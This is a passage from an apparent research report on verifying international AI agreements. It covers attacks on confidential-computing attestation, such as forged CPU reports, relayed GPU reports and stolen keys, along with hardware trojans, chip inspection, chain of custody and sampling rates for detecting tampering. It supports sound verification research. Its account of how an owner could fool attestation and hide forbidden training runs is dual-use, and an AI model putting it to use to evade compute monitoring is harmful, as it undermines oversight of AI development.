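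Chuang and colleagues bypassed attestation for NVIDIA GPUs without extracting a key from a GPU. They forged the CPU's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. Applications then accepted the server as a protected NVIDIA system, although its workloads ran without any of that protection. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers' explanation that GPU attestation fails because it relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine.

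If each GPU has its own key, an owner who has registered 40,000 GPUs still needs 40,000 genuine GPUs to respond to the verifier's checks. But the owner gains the ability to misrepresent where those GPUs are, what they are connected to and what software the rest of the server is running, which could be enough to hide a forbidden training run.

### Out of scope

Intel and AMD accepted the findings but said they had never promised that their products would withstand such attacks. Intel (2025) declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the standard public catalogue of security flaws, noting that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It said that an optional mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 server processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But a later Intel notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that TEE.fail extended the earlier work to those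 same processors and to the fourth generation. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations.

The makers' position is defensible for their usual customers. A bank that rents a server from Google mainly worries about hackers and other tenants, and Google has little reason to physically tamper with its own machines. Intel advises anyone relying on a report to find out how well the platform is physically protected. Under an AI agreement, that protection offers no reassurance, because the party providing it is also the party suspected of tampering.

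Current processors will probably keep this weakness. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption through an update. A fix would need new hardware and involve a trade-off, because the current design was part of an effort to increase how much memory the processor could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

NVIDIA's hardware has changed more substantially. Hopper didn't encrypt traffic between GPUs working together, while Blackwell encrypted it for groups of up to eight. The Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every link in the rack, according to VentureBeat. Its CPUs are NVIDIA's own, so the 2025 results, which concern Intel and AMD processors, don't directly apply to it. But encryption alone doesn't show that the rack's security would survive physical access, because the memory in all three demonstrations was encrypted too.

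More parts of the rack can now also sign reports. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the newest switches and network cards. But valid reports from separate parts don't prove that the parts belong to one machine. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, said that one problem the industry still has to solve is tying components together so that nobody can relay a report or substitute a part. Meanwhile, reliance on confidential computing is growing. *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), the Confidential Computing Consortium's account of a June 2026 summit, presents it as a foundation for running AI commercially and protecting the most advanced models.

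### Why one stolen key matters

Chuang and colleagues could use an attestation key stolen from one machine to sign false reports on any CPU, including one with no protection at all. If a verifier accepts reports from every genuine Intel processor, an attacker could in principle use one key to pass off a whole data centre of unapproved machines as genuine. The verifier could reject the key if it learned of the theft, but the machine's up-to-date status would not reveal it.

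The damage can be worse when machines share secrets. Chuang and colleagues examined Secret Network, a blockchain service meant to keep its users' data private. All the computers that ran it held the same master key, so breaking into one was enough to expose the entire network's confidential data. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if, for example, all its monitoring devices encrypted their logs with the same key.

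A verifier can limit the damage by keeping a list of approved processors and refusing reports from any others. Chuang and colleagues say that some blockchain services began adopting such lists and location checks after TEE.fail. A thief who stole one key could then impersonate only one listed machine, and simultaneous reports from different places under the same identity would look suspicious.

A list of approved machines works well against an outsider who can reach only a few servers, but less well against their owner. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for researchers of the Ethereum blockchain, puts the time for a TEE.fail attack at 15 minutes. If that figure held for every machine, ten technicians could work through 10,000 servers in 250 hours each, or about six working weeks. Laboratory work on individual chips would take years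 at that scale. The list forces the owner to repeat the attack on each server, but doing so might be practical unless something else reveals that the servers were opened.

### Tying a report to a place

An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. Rezabek and colleagues try to add this information by combining the CPU's report with one from a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security component that records how a server started. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. Some of the same start-up measurements appear in both reports, so the verifier can check that they match. This is meant to stop an operator from running the software on a machine at home while using a cloud server's TPM report as proof of location.

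Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google Cloud servers with Intel's TDX and proved mathematically that, under their assumptions, it resists such substitutions even if the software managing the server is malicious. One assumption is that the cloud company protects the server from physical attack. They argue that the company has good reason to do so, because if it were caught tampering, it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

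That argument is weaker between rival states. The cloud company may be the prover, or its government may order it to cooperate. Someone the verifier trusts would have to certify the location instead. An inspector could do this by recording the identities of the TPM, CPU and GPUs during a visit and then sealing the server. The TPM would help show that later reports came from the same server, but it couldn't show that nobody had moved or opened the server.

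*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a method that needs neither special hardware nor the maker's keys. It identifies a GPU by small differences in its memory timing and adds evidence about its position on the network. This might appeal to a verifier that distrusts NVIDIA. However, the method is designed for customers renting consumer graphics cards, and they face a much weaker opponent than a state that owns the data centre.

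### Six reasons for doubt

Physical access is only part of the problem with relying on an AI chip's own security. Baker and colleagues list six difficulties. The last column of the table covers how far guarding the room would help with each.

| Difficulty | Why it lowers confidence | Would a guarded room help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track records | Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features | Partly, by blocking attacks that need contact with the machine |
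| Weak security practices | Makers rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their designs | Little, because unknown flaws remain in the chip |
| Performance against security | Customers pay for speed and early release, and protection can reduce both | Partly, because the chip needs fewer physical defences of its own |
| Untrusted suppliers | A designer or factory may have added a hidden weakness | No, because the weakness arrives with the chip |
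| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the network | Yes, if the verifier trusts the guards |
| Lack of adaptability | Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production | Partly, by keeping attackers away from a known flaw |

These features have a quite discouraging track record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel TPM despite its high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. Such counts are hard to interpret because a company that looks harder will find more, but they show that experts still regularly find flaws in products that customers already use.

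Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that NVIDIA had no programme to pay outsiders who report security flaws. They also found that its GPUs lacked a separate module dedicated to security, which several of the experts they interviewed recommended. The GPUs relied on a processor with broader duties, which gives an attacker more code to search for mistakes. One of the experts said it was "very difficult" to convince hardware companies to give up performance for security.

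Baker and colleagues nevertheless regard on-chip features as the most direct way to see what a chip is doing. A chip could, for example, sign a certificate stating that a particular model came from particular code and training data. Developers have already built a limited version. In a trial with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute also used confidential computing to test models without either side revealing its secrets.

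Some security features have also become harder to defeat. In the early and mid-2010s, iPhone owners commonly got around Apple's secure boot, a practice called jailbreaking. Publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. This is encouraging because the attacker owns the device, as the prover does under an AI agreement. But iPhone owners don't usually have a government's laboratories, and states wouldn't publish the methods they found. A prover could also keep a flaw open by delaying updates, unless the agreement required them.

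Baker and colleagues conclude that it will probably remain possible to circumvent on-chip checks unless there is a major effort to secure them, which might include replacing millions of chips. They don't rule out that existing features are secure enough, and they think states could start with methods that are easier to deploy and adopt better on-chip features later.

### Guarded and unguarded rooms

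Attestation is valuable in a room with guards the verifier trusts. It can quickly check the firmware of thousands of GPUs, which no team of inspectors could do by hand, and it can reveal an outdated version or a changed setting that is invisible from outside. The guards make it much harder to attach the devices used in 2025, and a list of approved machines limits the harm if one key leaks. Hidden factory flaws and bribery remain possible. The Ethereum forum post points out that even a large cloud company's protection depends on keeping an insider away from the machines for those 15 minutes.

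The verifier doesn't need to employ all the guards, because seals and cameras could give similar confidence if they reliably showed that nobody had opened a server since the last inspection. The value of a signed report therefore depends on the quality of this fairly old-fashioned equipment.

Attestation can still expose a non-working replica, a careless operator or a company unwilling to risk handling special equipment, even when only the owner controls the room. That may be enough for ordinary domestic regulation. But if the owner is a state that wants to cheat, a valid report should barely change the verifier's mind, because the state could produce the same report whether or not it had altered the machine.

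## How can two parties who distrust each other inspect the same hardware?

If a state can produce a convincing report from an altered machine, its rival will want to examine the machine itself, and probably to attach monitoring devices such as power meters or network taps. The state being inspected (the prover) fears that such a device could be used for spying or sabotage. Its rival (the verifier) fears that the device could be rigged to pass every test and then report whatever the prover wants.

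The prover won't allow a sealed device that the verifier built in secret near its servers, and the verifier has no reason to believe the readings of a device that the prover built. Mutual inspection lets them check the device together.

Arms control specialists treat this as two separate jobs. The host of an inspection certifies the equipment by checking that it won't leak secrets. The inspector authenticates it by checking that it works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes how these jobs could clash under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. The process that reassured the host also gave it an excellent opportunity to tamper with the equipment. Inspectors who wanted to use their own equipment had to send it 30 days in advance. The host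 could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it, with an inspector present, and kept it in its own storage between uses.

### One design for both sides

Baker and colleagues propose four steps for any hardware or software that verification relies on. The parties disclose the design, authenticate the product by confirming that it matches the design, test it for weaknesses, and mitigate any they find. The steps apply to AI chips, but they are easier to follow with a simpler device, such as a power meter. Suppose two states want to install 10,000 power meters in each other's data centres.

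The two states would first agree on one design for both to use, as simple as possible and perhaps developed jointly. A state that planted a backdoor in the shared design would have the same backdoor in its own data centres, which should deter it if its rival might find the flaw. The states would then disclose the circuit diagrams, parts list and firmware to each other, or publish them. Petrie and Aarne think their guarantee processor could have an open design because it would be small, contain no trade secrets and not need to be especially fast.

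Disclosure is harder for a commercial product. The verifier could avoid the need for disclosure by choosing a designer and factory it already trusts, much as the US Department of Defense does through its Trusted Foundry Program, but the prover would then have to trust them too. Baker and colleagues also suggest analysing a secret design on a computer that keeps it confidential, but this only works if both sides have some other reason to trust the computer.

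Both states could send observers to the factory. Someone with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's masks, the stencils that determine its circuit pattern. Such a change needs several approvals, leaves a paper trail and may show up in testing. A government that controlled the factory could probably bypass the approvals, but it would still have to keep everyone involved quiet.

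Each side should pick a random sample of the meters only after they have been made, or the maker could prepare a few untampered copies for the laboratory. Inspectors scan most of the sample without damaging it and take a few meters apart. They compare what they find with the agreed parts list and circuit diagram, looking for an extra chip, an unexplained wire or different firmware. Both sides have to watch the remaining meters until they go into the data centres, since someone could swap one after the sample has passed.

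Perfect copies can still share a flaw, so the parties also test the design itself. They could invite experts to attack it, run standard test cases, or use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design behaves as specified. Such proofs have taken a lot of work and suit narrow designs best, though Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce that work. Publishing the design would also help. One person Baker and colleagues interviewed knew of a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source hardware because it is much easier to study.

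The parties can fix a firmware flaw with an update and revoke a stolen key. If the flaw is in the silicon, they may have to stop using the part and rely on another method. They also need to agree on who can sign firmware updates, because a dishonest designer with that authority could sign an update that adds a backdoor after the device has passed inspection.

The prover can also limit what a bad device could do by keeping the meters off the internet and physically restricting how much data they send. The verifier would then struggle to extract anything valuable or to send a shutdown signal to thousands of meters at once.

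### Taking a chip apart

An inspector can see and count the parts on a meter's circuit board, but the transistors inside its chips are far too small for that. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that even features of around 50 nanometres, which are large by current standards, are well below the resolution of X-ray imaging. Checking a chip's transistors therefore usually means destroying the chip.

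Technicians open the package and polish or etch away the chip one layer at a time, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains. They photograph each layer, typically with a scanning electron microscope, which can show much finer detail than a light microscope. They can then combine the images into a map of every layer.

The verifier needs to compare this map with two documents, the chip's layout and its netlist. The layout shows the shapes on every layer, and if the chip differs from it, someone may have changed the chip during manufacture. The netlist lists the chip's components and how they connect. Software can recognise transistors in the images, trace the wires between them and work out a netlist to compare with the one the designer disclosed. If the chip matches its layout but the layout doesn't match the netlist,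 the verifier has reason to suspect the designer. Only testing would reveal a backdoor in the disclosed circuit itself.

Chip companies already use these techniques to find faults and to support lawsuits over copied designs, but Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem. They also consider having the verifier rerun the design software and check that it produces the same layout. However, the software may give a different result each time, and designing a modern chip can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

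*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), cited in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), reports an encouraging trial of layout matching on four finished chips. One team imitated trojans by making small changes to the chips' digital layouts, and the other compared the altered layouts with electron microscope images of the chips. The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the most advanced chip, a 28-nanometre design from a generation already more than a decade old by then. AI chips have much finer features, so inspectors would probably miss more changes on them.

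### Years, dollars and trade secrets

*Design for Assurance* (2023) warns that taking apart and reconstructing a chip with billions of transistors may take years. For a rough estimate, suppose a chip measures 800 square millimetres, about the size of an H100, and each image pixel covers a square 5 nanometres across. A single layer then needs 32 trillion pixels, which would take one microscope 37 days at 10 million pixels per second. Baker and colleagues cite up to 100 layers for modern chips, and imaging 100 layers would take that microscope about ten years.

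They suggest several ways to speed this up. Inspectors could take 100 copies of the chip, strip each one down to a different layer, and image all the layers at once. They could also examine several copies of the same layer together, which they need to do anyway to remove noise, or use microscopes with many electron beams. With one copy per layer and the assumptions above, the imaging would take 37 days and 100 microscopes. At $30,000 per chip, the destroyed chips would cost $3 million, which is small next to the cost of a large data centre, though the microscopes and specialists would add a great deal.

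Inspectors could also scan only the most important part of the chip, such as a block of security circuits. If that block covered 4 square millimetres, one microscope could image all 100 layers in less than three weeks. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the rest of the chip used the block, because a designer could include a secure circuit as a decoy.

The risk of exposing trade secrets may be a bigger obstacle. The layout and netlist of a leading AI chip would be extremely valuable to a competitor. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspection would also benefit the chip's designer, since customers might have more confidence in a chip that outsiders had examined. They also point to reports that much of this intellectual property has already been stolen. That seems unlikely to persuade a company like NVIDIA, which would be giving its newest designs to the rivals it most wants to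 stay ahead of. A monitoring device with an open design would avoid most of this exposure.

Dissection destroys a chip, so inspectors can dissect only a sample, and even a flawless result doesn't directly prove anything about the rest. Their conclusions about the intact chips depend on having chosen the sample fairly. Dissecting one chip might be enough to expose a change to the main set of masks. But a factory could use a second set for a few batches, or someone could alter individual chips later, and a small sample could easily miss the affected chips.

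Researchers are working on ways to examine chips without destroying them. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) describes using a laser to image a circuit's logic states and find dormant malicious hardware. The researchers tested the method on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The method could let inspectors return a device to service after checking it, but the tests were on 28-nanometre chips, and it would be much harder to use on a finished AI chip inside its package.

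### From the factory to destruction

Dissecting a sample of chips provides evidence about the others only if nobody has swapped or altered those others. The verifier therefore needs a chain of custody (a record of where each chip has been and who had it) and must be able to check it at every stage. Baker and colleagues would check the chain of custody for random samples of chips, from manufacture until destruction, and might exempt people who own only a few.

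*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches how such a system could work, mostly with methods nuclear inspectors already use. At the factory, instruments on the production line would count the chips, inspectors would check purchases of materials against the declared output, and monitors at the exits would check for undeclared shipments. Video cameras could then accompany the chips in transit.

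At a data centre, inspectors would choose serial numbers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. An operator with missing chips could claim that it had just shipped them elsewhere, so Baker suggests requiring each site to keep any chip it receives for a minimum period. Inspectors would watch the exits to stop staff from moving undeclared chips between rooms during a visit. They would also examine some of the chips for tampering.

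The chain of custody extends to the chips' destruction, because an owner could otherwise claim to have melted down old chips and secretly keep them. Inspectors could watch the destruction in person or by camera. Alternatively, the owner could store the chips under supervision until they were too old to be useful.

The prover needs protection from the inspectors throughout this process. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, host-country representatives accompany inspectors continuously. Escorts can stop an inspector from photographing a screen or attaching a device to a server. But escorts can also warn the operator where the inspectors are heading, which is one reason to watch the exits.

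The greatest weakness of this scheme is that millions of AI chips are already in use, and nobody monitored their journey from the factory. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to verify the location and owner of many of them retroactively, but that could not show what anyone did to the chips before the record began. Inspectors would have to examine the chips themselves for earlier tampering.

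### Thirty years of trying to build a trusted warhead meter

Nuclear arms control offers the best evidence on whether rivals can come to trust the same electronics. A future treaty might require states to dismantle warheads, and inspectors would want to confirm that each warhead was real before its owner dismantled it. Radiation measurements could help confirm this, but they would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design.

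Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to solve this problem for nuclear warheads with an information barrier, a device that measures an object's radiation, analyses it internally and shows only whether the object passed. The host must be sure that the device can't leak the measurements, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch for faking a pass. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) observes that this moves the problem from the warhead to the device's software and electronics, which then need checking themselves.

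*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews projects to build warhead measurement systems that both host and inspector could trust. Most aimed for simplicity but didn't achieve it. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. A joint British and Norwegian project came closer, with a small processor and published software and circuit diagrams. But after thirty years, nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would allow near a real warhead and whose result an inspector would firmly believe. Part of the difficulty is that the inspector may want to examine the device after the measurement, when the host least wants anyone to open it.

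Kütt and Glaser proposed using 1970s technology. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its whole circuit and rebuilt it from individual transistors. It is also implausible that its designers planted a backdoor to defeat a warhead inspection over forty years later. In tests with small radioactive sources instead of warheads, the computer could distinguish a matching object from a slightly different one in two to three minutes.

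Kütt and Glaser's argument relies on the chip really being old. A manufacturer still makes the 6502, so a cheat could try to swap in a new chip with something added. They planned to explore checking chips with high-resolution X-ray microscopy or confirming their age directly.

Kowitt and colleagues have since removed digital processing altogether. They built a device from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. The device counts the neutrons that pass through an object at particular energies and displays the total as a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the sensitive signal. In tests with neutron beams, the device could distinguish plates of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real weapon component, from a fake made of depleted uranium.

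This is real progress, but designers have had to go to great lengths to make electronics easy to inspect. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component, and they have not yet worked out how the two parties would certify the components. They also leave the detector, power supply and cables for later work. A Rubin GPU has about 80 million times as many transistors as the processor that Kütt and Glaser chose for its simplicity.

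### Trojans with no extra parts

Comparing a chip with its layout works best when a trojan adds circuits or moves wires. In 2013 Becker and colleagues described a trojan that instead changes the dopants, the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. This can alter how a transistor behaves without changing its shape or connections.

*CRESS* (2026), a study of how to rate such threats, examines one version. A factory changes a single mask, which slightly alters some transistors in a circuit designed to hide an encryption key. The circuit still works, but someone with the right equipment can now measure its power use to work out the key. The factory must first work out which transistors to change, and *CRESS* rates the attack's complexity as high.

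*CRESS* states that electron microscopes can't detect this kind of change. *Two Countermeasures* describes detection as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, especially in large and advanced chips. It adds that some dopant trojans affect only 4 of the 32 transistors in a few of a chip's memory circuits and can pass the chip's built-in self-test.

Experimental evidence suggests that the changes can be seen. *TroLLoc* (2024), a proposal for making trojans harder to insert, cites *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, a reply to Becker's team by Sugawara and colleagues. Sugawara's team stripped a test chip down to the contacts just above its transistors and found that different dopants looked different under an electron microscope, because the dopants affected how the contacts charged under the beam. An inspector who images only the wiring above the contacts would miss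 these differences.

The dopant trojan is therefore a good reason to inspect more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that inspection is futile. Observers at the factory could also compare the dopant masks with the agreed design before production starts, though they would have to check that the factory used those masks. Sugawara and colleagues worked with a small test chip, and nobody has shown that inspectors could find a few altered transistors among hundreds of billions.

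### Should rivals give up on shared chips?

Some researchers think rivals should stop looking for a processor they can both trust. Cankaya calls mutual trust in silicon "borderline impossible between rival nations" in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. The paper cites dopant trojans, the nuclear record, and a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. Even a safe processor wouldn't be enough, because a network tap on an optical cable, for instance, needs another complex chip to turn the light into data.

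Cankaya instead proposes that the two parties jointly inspect only simple parts that direct the flow of data. For example, an optical splitter made of fused glass fibres can copy a signal without electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If that isn't enough, the parties can unplug it and send it to a laboratory. Each side would rely only on processors that its own country had made and assembled, and the two sides would check each other's results.

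Other researchers, including Petrie and Aarne, as well as Baker and colleagues, still hope for devices that both sides can vet. So do Harack, Trager and colleagues, who want to install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have verified. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they say they think states could, with serious effort, verify rules on AI development within a few years.

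To guard against trojans, Petrie and Aarne suggest using FPGAs for the guarantee processor. Their regular structure may make irregularities easier to spot, and a factory would find it hard to plant a useful trojan without knowing how the user will configure the circuits. Petrie and Aarne also suggest giving each AI chip three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide. A single compromised processor could not then approve forbidden work, although they accept that adding manufacturers may increase the risk of sabotage. The vote would fail if two of the processors shared a flaw.

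Cankaya's pessimism seems justified for complex chips. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU. Blackwell has roughly 200 billion transistors, so a proportional share for one unit would be about a billion, far more than anything in the nuclear projects. A power meter would need only a tiny fraction of that number, so the parties are much more likely to agree on one.

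Joint inspection may also be easier for AI than the nuclear record suggests. Arms control researchers typically built a few prototypes, whereas data centres might need thousands of identical devices, so the parties could destroy some and still have enough. The verifier also doesn't need proof that every device is free of tampering. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden and that random checks can deter it. The same reasoning supports random checks of jointly vetted chips, since a prover that rigged enough devices to hide a large training run would risk having one of them examined.

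That reasoning is less reassuring for the prover, because a single rigged network tap might be enough to steal a valuable model, and random sampling is bad at finding a single device. To prevent spying, controlling what leaves the device is therefore safer than relying on having found every trojan. Cankaya's design focuses mainly on such controls, and Baker and colleagues also recommend limits on outgoing data.

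Cankaya's approach still requires inspecting hardware, because the verifier's processors would sit inside the prover's building and inspectors would have to check that they were still the ones the verifier had sent. The plan also requires guards, cameras and random inspections. Cankaya presents it as a draft and invites experts to find its mistakes. Nobody has tested a complete version of either approach against a determined state.

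The positions are closer in practice than they first appear. Baker and colleagues also describe "trusted clusters", in which the verifier supplies and runs its own chips while the prover guards the room and controls what information leaves. The United States and China could each supply such chips because both have their own chip factories. Most countries don't, so under a treaty with many members they would have to either trust an ally's chips or help vet a shared design.

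## How much inspection is enough to deter tampering?

A verifier can't examine every device at every moment, but it doesn't need to if the prover is a covert adversary, meaning one that won't tamper with the hardware when the risk of discovery outweighs the likely gain. The amount of inspection needed to deter tampering depends on how much the prover stands to gain or lose and how many devices it has to alter.

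### When cheating stops paying

Aumann and Lindell (2010) introduced the covert adversary to cryptography in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They wanted people who distrust each other to calculate something jointly without revealing their private data. Methods that ruled out cheating were slow, so they proposed a weaker guarantee, that the honest side has at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor, of detecting any attempt to cheat. In one of their methods, one side prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies are enough for a deterrence factor of 50%, and ten give about 90%.

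Aumann and Lindell let users choose the number, since a cheater may weigh the risk of discovery against the benefits. In the simplest version of that weighing, cheating doesn't pay if

$$d \times L > G$$

where $d$ is the chance of detection, $L$ is the penalty and $G$ is the gain. If the penalty is four times the gain, the chance of detection must exceed 25%.

This assumes that a cheater keeps the gain even after discovery. If discovery also took the gain away, a 20% chance of discovery would be enough in the same example. Aumann and Lindell compare letting a cheater keep the gain to letting a bank robber keep the stolen money. A cheater in AI often would keep the gain because, as Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, people can copy a trained model's weights without anyone noticing. The 25% figure is therefore safer to use.

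Even certain detection won't deter a cheater who keeps a gain larger than the penalty. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret training run might be in this position. Inspectors would then have to discover the run early enough to reduce that advantage.

The verifier also has to guess how much the prover values cheating, and a wrong guess could have serious consequences. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival powers. In one example, a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter a secret advance, but a country that went ahead anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. This is a good reason to aim well above the minimum detection chance. Shavit and Baker both use 90% when estimating how many chips inspectors would need to examine.

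Petrie and Aarne also count on intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers, so inspections don't have to provide the whole chance of detection. If those other sources had a 10% chance of exposing the cheating, independently of inspections, then inspections would need only about a 17% chance of catching it to bring the overall chance to 25%.

Harsher penalties may help less than the inequality suggests. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a standard model in which inspectors choose how often to inspect and citizens choose how often to offend. In equilibrium, the inspection rate equals the gain divided by the penalty, which is again 25% in the example. But the rate of offending depends only on the inspectors' costs and rewards. If the penalty rises, inspectors inspect less, and citizens offend as often as before. An agreement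 could avoid this by fixing the number of inspections in advance, so the verifier can't cut them to save money when tampering seems unlikely.

### How many devices to check

Suppose the prover has altered a share $p$ of its devices. A device chosen at random is unaltered with probability $1-p$, and $n$ such devices are all unaltered with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is therefore

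$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the devices are altered, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are altered, 288 checks have a 25% chance, which is just enough to deter tampering in the earlier example. The table assumes that an inspector always recognises an altered device.

| Altered share | Altered GPUs in a data centre of 40,000 | Checks for a 25% chance | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% |
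|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 6 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 400 | 29 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 288 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the fleet, just as a random poll of 1,000 people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one. Fleet size matters only when the sample is a substantial part of the fleet, and then it helps the verifier, because each check leaves fewer devices that could be the altered ones. In a fleet of 1,000 devices with ten altered, 300 checks would find at least one altered device with about 97% probability.

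But a cheater usually needs a certain number of chips, and that number is a smaller share of a larger fleet. The 2,048 GPUs that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model would be about 5% of a 40,000-GPU data centre, and 57 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. In a national fleet of 4 million, the same GPUs would be only 0.05%, and the same chance would take about 5,850 checks. The number of checks needed to catch a training run of a given size therefore grows roughly in proportion to the fleet.

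Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors can later check whether a chip took part in a forbidden run. He estimates that inspectors would have to sample about 770 chips a year from a stock of 100,000, or 77,000 from a stock of 10 million, to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 2.4 million samples a year from the larger stock. Sampling is therefore much better suited to enforcing limits on the largest runs than on small ones.

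A government could also take a few chips from each of many companies, so that no company was missing a suspicious number. To catch this, Shavit proposes sampling the whole stock as if it had a single owner. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that this would take 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. Each would do about four checks per working day, which seems reasonable for checking serial numbers, logs and signs of tampering, but far too fast for taking chips apart.

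### When inspectors miss things

A check detects tampering only if it picks an altered device and reveals the alteration. The share $p$ in the formula therefore becomes $p \times d$, where $d$ is now the chance that checking an altered device reveals the alteration. If that chance is 50% and 1% of devices are altered, the 300 checks have about a 78% probability of finding at least one, and reaching 95% takes about 600 checks.

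*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of how to find hidden AI clusters, makes a similar adjustment for visits to suspected sites. It assumes each visit has an independent chance $d$ of finding a hidden cluster, so the probability that two visits both miss it is $(1-d)^2$. If one visit has a 50% chance of finding the cluster, two visits have a 75% chance.

The assumption that misses are independent may be too generous. If inspectors miss half of all alterations because they are sometimes careless, further checks help. But if they miss half because their instruments can't detect half of the possible methods, a prover that knew which methods were undetectable would use one of those, and repeating the same checks would not find it. In the trial of matching chips to their layouts, the misses were all on one chip, so errors seem to cluster. Using different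 kinds of examination on different devices would be a better precaution than repeating the same one.

### Lost chips and crowded halls

The formula also assumes that the owner hands over every device the inspectors ask for. If the owner can see which devices the inspectors choose before reporting any as lost, it can falsely report just the altered ones among them as lost, and the inspection will find nothing.

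The verifier can require the owner to declare its losses before the sample is drawn, count any later disappearance as a failed check, and ask for the remains of broken chips. Suppose one chip in 1,000 ordinarily goes missing undeclared. A sample of 300 would then include three or more missing chips by chance in only about one in 280 inspections, whereas an owner hiding 1% of its chips would have to explain three missing chips on average. An owner hiding 40 chips out of 40,000 could escape detection more easily.

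If inspectors choose devices at random from the whole site, the location of the altered ones doesn't affect the chance of finding them. But inspectors will be tempted to save time by checking many devices in one place. Imagine a data centre with ten halls of 4,000 GPUs each, and 400 altered GPUs all in one hall. If the inspectors choose one hall at random and check 300 GPUs there, they have only about a 10% chance of finding an altered one, because they will probably be in the wrong hall. If they check 30 GPUs in each hall, the chance is about 96%.

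The same problem arises inside a rack. A compute tray in NVIDIA's current racks holds four GPUs, so an inspector could check 300 GPUs by opening 75 trays. But if the owner altered whole trays at a time, these would count as only 75 independent checks, and the chance of detecting tampering with 1% of the GPUs would fall from 95% to 53%. Sampling one GPU from each of 300 trays would keep the chance at 95% but interrupt four times as many trays.

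Inspections interrupt a data centre's work. In a rough calculation, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, a 40,000-GPU data centre would lose about 0.2% of its annual computing time to an inspection of 300 chips, and 0.8% to four such inspections a year. A state might well accept the larger loss, but a company would certainly notice it.

### Several small inspections or one large one

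A cheater that leaves its alterations in place has to escape detection at every inspection. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and recognises a fault 80% of the time, which gives a 32% chance of finding a particular fault. Over three annual audits, the chance rises to about 69%. The book recommends improving the detection rate or choosing better targets rather than hiring more auditors. In its formula, doubling the number of checks has the same effect as doubling the detection rate, so whether this is good advice depends on which is cheaper. For chips, automated firmware checks may be cheaper than better microscopes.

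Spreading the checks over the year can also reveal tampering earlier. If 0.1% of the chips are altered and stay that way, four rounds of 72 checks have the same 25% chance overall of finding an altered chip as one round of 288, but the first round comes after three months instead of twelve.

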